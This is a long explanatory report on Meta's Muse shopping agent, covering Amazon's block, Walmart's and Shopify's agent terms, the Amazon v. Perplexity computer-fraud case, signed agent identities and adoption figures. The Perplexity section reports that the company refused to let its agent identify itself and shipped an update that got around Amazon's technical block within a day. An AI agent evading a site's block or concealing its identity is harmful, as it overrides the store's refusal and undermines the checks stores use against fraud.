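Agents that try to buy things have done no better. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked ChatGPT Agent to order dental chews for a puppy and found it could do nothing on Amazon. Google's Gemini also failed. In late September 2026, TechSpot reported that Amazon was still working to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

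Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* put Amazon's investment in OpenAI at $50 billion. If Amazon restricts OpenAI's agents despite that investment, its block on Muse is unlikely to be mainly about rivalry with Meta.

Amazon has also tightened its rules for sellers. Under an agreement that took effect on 4 March, sellers' AI tools must identify themselves, and Amazon can disable a tool immediately, without an appeal. Sellers had fifteen days to read the new terms, according to thesythesis.ai. The rules cover software that sellers use to run their businesses, but here too Amazon decides which agents may operate in its store.

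### The talks between Amazon and Meta

The block was still in place on 25 November, when Herrera reported that the two companies had met several times to discuss ending it. Both declined to comment. It was unclear whether they would reach an agreement, which would probably need the approval of both chief executives.

Jassy had already said at a conference in November that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". He did not specify what that meant. Amazon might ask Meta for payment, data about shoppers or a promise to show Amazon's sponsored products in Muse.

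Herrera's sources say two major issues in the talks are advertising and how the companies will handle search results. Amazon doubts the quality of the results Muse would give its customers. The companies must also settle how the agent would connect to the store, which could include identification and passwords. But the talks over advertising suggest that security was not Amazon's only reason for blocking Muse.

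Amazon helps govern UCP, so it could presumably give Muse a connection that does not involve giving Meta a password. Finding a technical route may therefore not be the main obstacle. Amazon would still have to decide which products Muse could see and whether paid listings came first.

Waiting hurts both companies. Muse cannot buy from the store that many Americans try first, and Amazon approached the Black Friday sales unable to take orders through Muse. The block also affects sellers on Amazon. A shoe company that gets most of its orders through Amazon may lose a sale to a competitor on Shopify, and it cannot restore Muse's access to its own products on Amazon.

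### Walmart's terms for Muse

Walmart, by contrast, introduced tools on 21 October that let agents such as Muse shop for its customers, according to Jamaica Observer's *Walmart welcomes AI shopping agents* (2026). Customers create an "Agent Profile", in which they choose either to approve each purchase or to let the agent spend up to a limit. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart keeps these orders separate from the ones customers place themselves, which should make an agent's mistakes easier to find.

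In November Walmart and Meta announced that people could shop for Black Friday deals through Muse. *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026) describes the process. The shopper opens Muse, signs in to a Walmart account and returns to the assistant. If the shopper asks for running shoes, for example, Muse passes the request to Walmart, which sends back suitable products and helps fill the basket. Muse does not receive the shopper's Walmart purchase history, and the shopper can delete the agent's profile at any time.

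This arrangement addresses most of Amazon's complaints. Walmart agreed to it in advance and knows when an agent is placing the order. The sign-in step also suggests that shoppers give their password to Walmart, not Meta. Walmart calls the underlying system Agent Gateway and plans to open it to other developers, so Meta may not keep this advantage over other assistants for long.

Walmart has also kept control of the search results. Manic (2026) points out in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. Muse doesn't search the whole store, so it may pick the cheapest pair of shoes on Walmart's list when Walmart sells a cheaper pair that isn't on the list.

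Amazon might accept terms like these, since they would let it influence what Muse recommends. But it has more to lose than Walmart, because many of the orders Muse brought to Amazon would come from its existing customers, while Walmart might win orders that would otherwise have gone to Amazon.

### Instacart, Best Buy, Target and eBay

Сизов reports that Instacart, the grocery delivery service, has also joined Muse. Grocery shopping suits an agent quite well because people buy many of the same things each week, though an agent that substitutes the wrong item can spoil a meal. 凤凰网 lists Best Buy, the electronics chain, among Meta's partners, alongside Shopify and Walmart.

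Target's early support for UCP shows an interest in selling through agents, but it was not a decision to admit Meta's.

eBay restricted agents well before Meta had one to send. From 20 February 2026 it banned outside shopping agents, including "buy-for-me" agents and AI bots that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight. Like Amazon, it is developing a shopping agent of its own. It is less clear how eBay's ban applies to Muse, which asks the user to approve each purchase. If eBay objects only to orders that nobody has reviewed, Muse's approval step might satisfy it. If it means to exclude every outside agent, the customer's approval makes no difference.

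## Whether a store may refuse an agent its customer has sent

A customer with an Amazon account may log in and order running shoes, but Amazon says it may turn away an agent the customer sends to do the same thing with the same account and card. In practice it already does. It is less clear how far the law will help Amazon do this. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court decided that Amazon probably could not use anti-hacking law against an agent made by Perplexity, an AI company. But the judges left Amazon free to make rules for its own customers, and they relied on details of Perplexity's software that differ from Muse's.

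### The agent as the customer's delegate

One view is that an agent has whatever permission its user has. The customer owns the account, approves the purchase and pays for it, and could have done every step without the agent. People often send someone else to shop for them, and few shopkeepers mind.

In court, Perplexity compared its agent to Safari, Apple's web browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at Amazon's checkout without anyone concluding that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. It added that its agent was only software, with no intent apart from what the user told it to do. In public, the company said it was "fighting for the rights of users" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also argued that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales, but that Amazon ignored this because it wanted to show people ads (Insurance Journal, 2025).

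The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, both civil liberties groups, supported Perplexity for a different reason. In a brief described on the institute's page *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), they warned that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. A rule against shopping agents could also apply to software a reporter uses to study a website.

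Customers can give an agent only the permission they have themselves, which is a problem for the delegate argument. One of Amazon's conditions for letting customers in is that an agent must leave when Amazon asks. Similarly, someone with a non-transferable gym membership can't lend it to a friend, even if both of them want to. Perplexity's supporters therefore need another reason why Amazon's condition should not count.

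### The store as owner and author of its terms

Amazon owns its store's computer systems and pays to run them, and its customers accept its terms when they shop there. Amazon can argue that a customer's consent covers the customer's own information but does not entitle another company to use Amazon's computers. Insurance Journal reported that Amazon, in its complaint, called Perplexity's conduct trespass and said that using "code rather than a lockpick" made it no less unlawful.

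Amazon also rejects the comparison with Safari, because an ordinary browser displays pages and waits for a person to click, whereas Perplexity's agent picks the next step using instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had said the agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

Amazon (2025) also raised practical complaints in a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025. It objected that Perplexity's agent did not offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery, which can save time and reduce the number of shipments. Amazon also said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure.

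The security complaint is the more serious of the two, because a customer who chooses an agent can accept a slower delivery, but a leaked password may leave Amazon dealing with fraud. The ownership argument does not depend on either complaint. If that argument is right, Amazon could exclude a safe agent merely for ignoring the ads, which is why Perplexity's supporters find it alarming.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

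Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, in 2025. It runs on the user's device, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier anyway. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to the complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity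 knowingly changed how its agent identified itself after the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in the 1980s against hacking, and a similar California law. Both are criminal laws that also let victims sue. For its federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

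Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California first indicated that the case was close, but on 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the users' permission made no difference to the result. She accepted the hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet as Amazon's loss.

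Perplexity appealed the day after the order, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the appeal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, again called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

### The appeals court's ruling

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove even the first part of its claim, that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

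Smith began with the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or database. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the court had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Smith concluded that the customer had. Only the browser on the customer's device communicated with Amazon's servers, and receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by themselves amount to entry.

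Smith quoted the technical facts from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group had filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The brief states that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers".

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts on one page. Power sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. Smith answered that the earlier judges had only assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether Power was authorised. This is a fair reading, but it leaves the older decision in force, so a store that can prove that an agent accessed its computers may still be able to override the customer's permission.

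The panel was also reluctant to read a criminal law broadly. Under the rule of lenity, courts read genuinely ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Smith noted that if Perplexity were hacking Amazon, the customers who asked it to shop might be guilty of helping, and he doubted that Congress had intended this. Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as its federal one, although Smith acknowledged that "access" may have a broader meaning in the state law.

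Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. It had submitted statements that the Assistant "may not select the best price", but Smith thought this harm was abstract and was unsure how much customers would blame the agent they had chosen. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. Amazon would need better evidence if it made similar charges against Muse in court.

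Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the CFAA applies to such agents. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for retailers, called the decision an "early and influential guidepost". It is influential mainly because there are so few other rulings to follow. The judges ruled only on a temporary order, using the evidence they had at the time, and Smith wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents.

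The judges also did not order Amazon to admit Comet. Smith wrote in a footnote that the outcome did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the judges asked who accessed the store instead of whether Perplexity had authorisation. They therefore did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the store has refused.

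### What followed the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amazon's claim that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. The accusation could be important because the panel relied on an account of what those servers did. If Amazon can show that they reached its store directly, the main reason for the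 August ruling would no longer apply to Comet.

Constantin also noted that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The change is sensible given the footnote about terms of service, but contracts usually bind only the people who agreed to them. Amazon told Muse users in a pop-up that the agent had broken conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon can close those customers' accounts, but to win against the company behind an agent, it would probably have to show that the company had also accepted the terms or had wrongfully caused customers to break them. The Ninth Circuit decided neither point, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for its agent's actions.

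No ruling on the amended complaint appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Muse's browser on Meta's servers

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own device, but Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. When Muse shops on Amazon through its browser, a computer that Meta operates requests the page. EFF's argument to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's would therefore not apply to Meta.

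The law firm Shumaker argues that a system's architecture could be critical in future cases, because the judges looked closely at how the user, the local browser and the two companies' servers were connected. Smith also wrote that the court was not deciding whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control its agent in such a way as to enter Amazon's servers.

Amazon could argue that Meta does this with Muse. Meta's model chooses each click, Meta's Sentinel has to approve it, and Meta's machine carries it out. Meta also stores the customer's password, whereas Perplexity said its users' passwords stayed on their own devices. The California law might suit Amazon's argument even better, because it defines access to include causing input to another computer.

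Meta could reasonably reply that the user is the shopper, because it sets aside each virtual machine for one person, who tells Muse what to do and approves the purchase. Similarly, if someone shops on a rented computer in a data centre, most people wouldn't say that the data centre's owner had visited the store. Smith's worry about turning customers into accomplices also applies to Muse, which has millions of users.

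Amazon's claim of unauthorised access would probably be stronger against Meta than it was against Perplexity, though far from certain to succeed. If a court accepted that Meta accessed the store, Meta would have to explain why it kept sending Muse after Amazon had asked it to stop. Power Ventures lost on similar facts. But no court has decided whether a company "accesses" a website when a customer's agent runs on the company's servers.

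Neither Amazon nor Meta appears to have sued the other over Muse, and in late November they were still negotiating. Both have reasons to avoid a trial. Amazon doesn't need a court to keep Muse out as long as its block works, and losing in court would strengthen every other agent company's position. Meta would risk a ruling that its cloud design breaks anti-hacking law, and other retailers could use that ruling against it.

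### Telling a buying agent from a scraper or a fraudster

To admit some agents and refuse others, a store first has to recognise them. It can see each request's network address and user-agent string, and how quickly the visitor moves between pages. An agent comparing running shoes and a scraper copying the store's prices may both open dozens of product pages in a minute from an address in a data centre. The agent doesn't show that it intends to buy until it reaches the checkout, where it can resemble a fraudster's software testing stolen card numbers.

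Stores already receive a lot of automated traffic. PPC Land reported in September that 53% of web requests were automated, and that no widely used method could distinguish a customer's agent from a scraper. A store that blocks all suspicious traffic will lose some orders and may also block people who browse in unusual ways.

A store can't rely on the user-agent string to identify an agent, because the visitor supplies it. A scraper can call itself Muse, and an agent can give the name of an ordinary browser. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but even honest agents have little reason to comply if the store uses that information to block them, which was Perplexity's position.

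Signed requests make the name much harder to fake. The agent's maker creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a store, and the signature usually covers the site's address and an expiry time. The store checks the signature against the published key. An impostor using Muse's name can't produce a valid signature without Meta's secret key, and the expiry time limits how long it can use one it intercepts. The internet standard HTTP Message Signatures defines a common way to do this.

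Stores, or the companies that filter their traffic, would still need a list of keys they trust. Some businesses are building services for this. In July, Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies, joined a scheme for checking agents' identities run by the credit-data company Experian, according to PPC Land. If only well-known companies get onto these lists, a customer who writes their own shopping software may have it treated as a scraper.

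If an agent's signature is reliable, a store can admit the agent fully, limit what it does or refuse it. A shoe shop might let Muse read product pages and fill a basket but require the customer to confirm any order over $200 on the shop's own site. It might also limit how many pages Muse can open in an hour, or block it from seeing the customer's order history. Shopify already grades agents' access this way. A store can refuse a signed agent without inconveniencing the customer, who can still log in and shop without it.

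A signature proves who runs the agent, but not that the customer agreed to the purchase. A thief with a customer's password could tell the genuine Muse to order shoes, and every request would carry a valid signature from Meta. The store needs separate evidence of the customer's consent and still has to check for fraud.

### What a structured checkout settles

Shopify's structured checkout supplies both kinds of evidence through the agent's credentials and the Shop Pay token. The store knows that software is placing the order and who is responsible for that software, and Meta does not need the customer's password for the store.

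A structured connection would meet several of Amazon's objections to Muse, including its lack of identification and its storage of passwords. Constantin reported that Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data. With a structured connection, the store decides which account details to send, so it could supply a delivery address and withhold years of past orders.

Amazon's complaint about personalisation would be harder to settle. According to Constantin, Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Amazon could send Muse a personalised list, but Muse would still choose what to show from it. Amazon would also still worry about advertising and customer loyalty, and a clean technical connection might add to those worries by making Muse more convenient to use.

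Nor does a structured checkout prevent bad choices. A store can receive a correctly signed and approved order for the wrong shoes.

The legal dispute largely disappears when a store agrees to the connection, because an agent that has the store's permission is not trespassing. But Shopify enrols merchants automatically, so a merchant can give that permission without knowing it. If a merchant switches the channel off, Muse may still use its browser to visit the store. The merchant then has the same problem as Amazon, with far fewer engineers to deal with it.

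## Whether shoppers will let an agent buy for them

Meta has published far more about how many people have Muse than about how many buy things with it. Someone can download the app and never set it up, or use it for email but not for shopping. Others will ask it about a product and then buy it on the store's own site. Only an order that Muse places shows that a shopper has let an agent buy for them, and these orders are the hardest to count.

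### Downloads and accounts

Muse reached first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). On 22 September, Revell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* that Muse was ahead of ChatGPT among free apps. The ranking mostly reflects recent downloads, so a new app can pass ChatGPT with a small fraction of its users.

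People had downloaded Muse more than 5 million times by 1 October, according to Hutchinson's *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026). The latest estimate, from Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, is 10.9 million downloads by about 20 October, 10.2 million of them in the US (Ammon News, *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days*, 2026). Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads within 40 days, and most of those were games.

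Meta paid for some of this growth. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse took up 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cautions that these shares do not give a dollar amount. The shares suggest that many people installed Muse because they kept seeing ads for it, which is a weaker sign of interest than looking for a shopping agent.

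On 21 October Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). By 9 November the number had passed 11 million. Growth had clearly slowed, even allowing for rounding. If the number rose from just over 10 million to almost 12 million in those 19 days, Muse was still adding people at less than half its earlier pace.

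### Regular use

Around the start of October, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million used it in some way, presumably including people who opened the app or read something Muse had prepared without asking for anything new.

Zuckerberg said three weeks later that a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day, which would be about 2.5 million. Sensor Tower, an outside company using a different method, estimated the same number of daily users for 16 October, so Meta's figure is probably about right.

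Ammon News reports Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse kept 30% of its US users seven days after they installed the app and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other competitors. Muse's 14-day figure is normal for a new app.

Zuckerberg also compared Muse with Threads, Meta's rival to X. Osmonbekov reports him saying that Muse was at more than twice the level "that Threads started at." This makes much more sense as a comparison of retention, the share of people who keep using an app, which is how 东方财富网 translates it. Osmonbekov puts the statement after the number of accounts, but Zuckerberg can't have meant accounts, because Threads gained 100 million of them in its first week in 2023.

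### Shopping questions and completed purchases

Zuckerberg said on the October call that shopping is the most common use of Muse. In 东方财富网's translation, he also said that more than a quarter of users did something related to shopping. If he was counting everyone who had set up an account, that is at least 2.5 million people. But "related to shopping" is loose, and someone who asked which running shoes suit flat feet would probably count even if they bought nothing.

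Meta does not appear to have published how many purchases people have completed with Muse, or how many people have made one. Zuckerberg gave only the average purchase, which was over $200. That average includes travel, according to the summary 东方财富网 published with its translation, so a typical shop order could be much smaller. For example, nine $100 shoe orders and one $1,100 holiday would average $200.

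The best evidence that Muse completes a meaningful number of purchases is indirect. Zuckerberg said Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because "the volumes were above what any of us expected". Questions about products would not have used up a credit limit. But Zuckerberg did not say how high the limits were or how much Meta had expected people to spend, and Stripe declined to comment to Osmonbekov.

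Zuckerberg also said that Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps, had never seen so much traffic from a single connection. That is weaker evidence, because people link their bank accounts for budgeting as well as for shopping.

If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase by late October, they would have spent $500 million, roughly equal to 0.4% of the $119.1 billion of goods that Shopify's merchants sold from July to September. The real figure could be higher if some people buy often, or far lower if most only ask questions, but in either case the average merchant would hardly have noticed Muse in its first six weeks.

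Jassy's remark that few Amazon customers buy through outside agents supports the same conclusion, but Amazon was blocking many of the agents that might have placed orders.

On 1 December Meta began selling Muse Charm, a $299 pocket-sized AI device that US customers can buy only through Muse, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Offers $299 Muse Charm Device via Muse App* (2026). This gives Meta's fans a reason to try a purchase through the assistant. Some buyers will connect a payment method for the first time and may use it again elsewhere. But sales of the device will be a poor measure of whether people prefer to shop through an agent, because US customers can't buy it any other way.

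### What people say in surveys

*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), published three days after Muse launched, contrasted the excitement with a survey by *Vogue Business*, a fashion industry publication. Only 31% of respondents said they would let an AI agent shop for them, even one familiar with their taste and past purchases, and 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries. 72% said they would withhold their card details from an AI, 46% their browsing history and 40% their location.

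The survey is more useful for fashion than for shopping in general. More than half of the respondents had never used AI to shop for clothes or beauty products, and only 2% said it consistently understood their personal style. Many people enjoy choosing clothes and would see little point in leaving that to an agent, but they might be glad to have one handle routine purchases such as printer ink.

Stripe's *What Link data tells us about AI spending* reports more favourable results from a survey of 394 users of its Link wallet. Eighty percent had used a chat-based agent in the past month, and half used AI for shopping research at least once a month. They had already chosen to store their cards in a digital wallet, so they are probably more comfortable with new ways of paying than most shoppers. The shopping figure also covers only research, where the person still does the buying.

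The same post reports that the biggest spenders on AI among Link's customers raised their monthly spending from $183 in December 2025 to $359 in March 2026. They spent that money on AI products, such as subscriptions, so the increase does not show that anyone let an agent buy their groceries.

### Why surveys and behaviour differ

The *Vogue Business* results are more consistent with Muse's popularity than they seem. Ten million accounts would cover only about 3% of adults in the US and Canada. If even half of the 31% who said they were willing meant it, Muse could grow several times over without persuading any sceptics.

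People may also reject an idea in general but accept a particular version of it. "Would you share your card details with an AI?" makes people think of a chatbot holding their card number. With Link, Muse never sees the number, and the shopper approves the total before Muse pays. Someone among the 72% could accept that arrangement without changing their mind. Others would first ask Muse to find the shoes, then to fill the basket and only later to pay, and might never feel they had made a big decision to trust it.

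People can also tell a researcher that they like the idea of an agent, install one, and still buy things themselves because it is quicker. Muse is free to install, so downloads probably overstate how many people are ready to let it spend their money.

Some of the reluctance is specific to Meta. Sataua cites Meta's record on personal information, including a $5 billion penalty in 2019 from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to PYMNTS, Meta launched Muse despite concerns inside the company about how the agent handles the sensitive data it needs. Most users will never hear about those concerns, but a widely reported theft of Muse users' data could change their behaviour faster than surveys would predict.

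Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, expects more people to use agents for tedious jobs such as comparing deals across several sites. "I wouldn't say it's a tipping point," he told CBS News (*Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026), though he considers Muse an important step.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI had already tried to sell products inside a chat. It launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 for ChatGPT users in the US, starting with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. A user who asked for birthday present ideas could press a button beside a suggestion, confirm the delivery address and card, and pay. Stripe processed the payment, and the merchant handled shipping and returns.

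Shopify merchants paid OpenAI a 4% fee on top of their usual processing costs, even for customers who might have come to the store anyway.

OpenAI has since gone back to sending buyers to stores to check out, though ChatGPT still influences what people buy. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says that Shopify products may appear in ChatGPT when they are relevant and that "users check out on the merchants' online store".

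PYMNTS described Instant Checkout as "shuttered" in September 2026 and concluded that signing up merchants does not mean shoppers will buy inside an agent. Shoppers' reluctance is one plausible explanation for its failure. Another is that they found too few of the products they wanted. A person who can pay in the chat for a candle but not for shoes will get used to leaving the chat. The closure alone can't show which problem mattered more, and each would have made the other worse. Merchants have little reason to connect to a checkout nobody uses, and with few shops connected, shoppers have little reason to try it.

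Muse has an advantage because its browser mode lets it buy from stores that have never signed up. PYMNTS also lists PayPal and Ticketmaster among the companies that give Muse access. Concert tickets may suit an agent better than birthday presents, since the buyer already knows what they want and may need to buy quickly.

People also use ChatGPT and Muse for different reasons. Most ChatGPT users want an answer, and a payment button is an extra. Meta presents Muse as an assistant that does errands, so its users have at least accepted the idea of handing over a task before they ask it to buy something.

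ChatGPT's experience is still relevant to Muse because a shopper who has found the right shoes is usually one tap away from the store's own page, where their address may already be saved and the returns policy is easy to find. An agent has to improve on buying there, and for a single product from a familiar store the improvement is small. Muse is more useful when a purchase involves several stores or a long wait for a price to fall.

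Meta's planned commission could cause the other problem OpenAI had. If the commission is much more than merchants pay for a sale on their own sites, some will prefer Muse to send shoppers there instead.

### Figures on AI traffic and orders

Companies often support their forecasts for agents with figures that don't measure purchases by agents. According to Adobe data that Reuters reported and Sataua repeated, visits to US retail websites from AI assistants rose 693.4% during the 2025 holiday season, which ended eight months before Muse existed. Total online spending rose 6.8% over the same period, to $257.8 billion. A shop whose visits from AI assistants rose from 100 one year to 793 the next would match the increase in visits. If 2% of those visitors bought something, the shop would gain about 14 orders, all placed by people who visited the site.

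Shopify counts orders, which is a closer measure of whether shoppers will let an agent buy for them, but its 3.3-fold growth includes shoppers who followed a link and paid themselves. Its conversion figure for Shopify Catalog compares two kinds of AI search, so it doesn't measure whether shoppers want an agent to pay. Shopify could answer much of the question by publishing how many orders customers complete by direct checkout.

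Stripe's *Meet the new marketplace* claims that agents "convert at over four times the rate of traditional ecommerce" and that one in four Americans use AI to shop. Stripe sells payment tools for agents, so it benefits if merchants believe the conversion claim. That claim could easily be true but less significant than it seems.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shoe shop's website and 20 of them buy, a rate of 2%. Another 50 ask an agent about the shop's shoes and four buy, a rate of 8%. The agent's conversion rate is four times the website's, but it brings in a fifth as many orders. Its users were already more likely to buy, because many website visitors are only browsing, while people who take the trouble to instruct an agent often know what they want. Some of those four would have bought the shoes from the website anyway.

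### Tests of Muse's shopping

The PYMNTS article *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that in Muse's first week, it completed none of the three ordinary errands a reporter gave it. The reporter asked it to reorder six rolls of toilet paper from Amazon, which had not yet blocked it, order a pizza from Domino's and book a table through the reservation service Resy.

Before Muse could look up the earlier order, the user had to supply the Amazon password through a secure link. Muse also needed separate permissions for Gmail and the calendar. It then tried to pay through Link, but the checkout still failed. The reporter did not blame the AI's reasoning for these problems. Reordering the toilet paper by hand took less than 30 seconds.

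Three errands in one week are a small sample, and someone else's test order of tank tops from Amazon did succeed that month. Much of the delay was also one-time setup, so a second order would have been quicker if the first had worked. Reordering a familiar product from a store with a saved card is about the easiest purchase there is, so an agent could save almost no time. A search for discontinued shoes across 15 small shops would have been a fairer test of what Muse is for.

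Muse's trouble with ordering a pizza is harder to excuse, because the task involves a few choices and a payment, and people would expect a personal agent to manage it. PYMNTS compared Muse to an intern who needs supervision at every step. Meta has had three months to improve Muse since the test, and daily use grew during the autumn, so the test is now better evidence of why early users gave up than of how well Muse shops today.

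All three failures were also unfinished orders. These waste the customer's time, but they are less serious than an agent confidently ordering the wrong thing, which costs somebody money.

### Who pays for a wrong order

Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes in size 10 and Muse puts a size 9 in the basket. The shopper glances at the $94 total and approves it. The store has sent what was ordered, so the shopper has to rely on its returns policy, as they would after choosing the wrong size themselves. They may have to pay the return postage, and the store loses its processing fee. Link's free returns might cover the postage if the purchase is eligible.

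The shopper could complain to Meta that Muse ignored the instruction, and the conversation would show the size they asked for. Meta could respond that the shopper had approved the purchase. The shopper's case would be stronger if the approval card left out the size, because they would have agreed to a price without being able to see the mistake.

If the store sends a size 9 after Muse correctly ordered a 10, the store is responsible, even though software placed the order. A Shopify merchant would probably also have to refund the shopper if Muse had described the shoes wrongly.

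If Muse placed an order the shopper never approved, the shopper's bank would also be involved. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. But because the shopper gave Muse permission to use the wallet, the bank might decide that the purchase was authorised, even if Muse went beyond its instructions. The single-use cards that Stripe issues for stores outside Link reduce this risk.

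British shoppers are better protected against simple mistakes than US shoppers because they can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. US federal law gives no general right to return something bought online.

That right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, and travel is part of what people buy with Muse. A non-refundable room booked for the wrong weekend can cost the customer its full price, whereas a pair of shoes in the wrong size costs a few dollars in postage.
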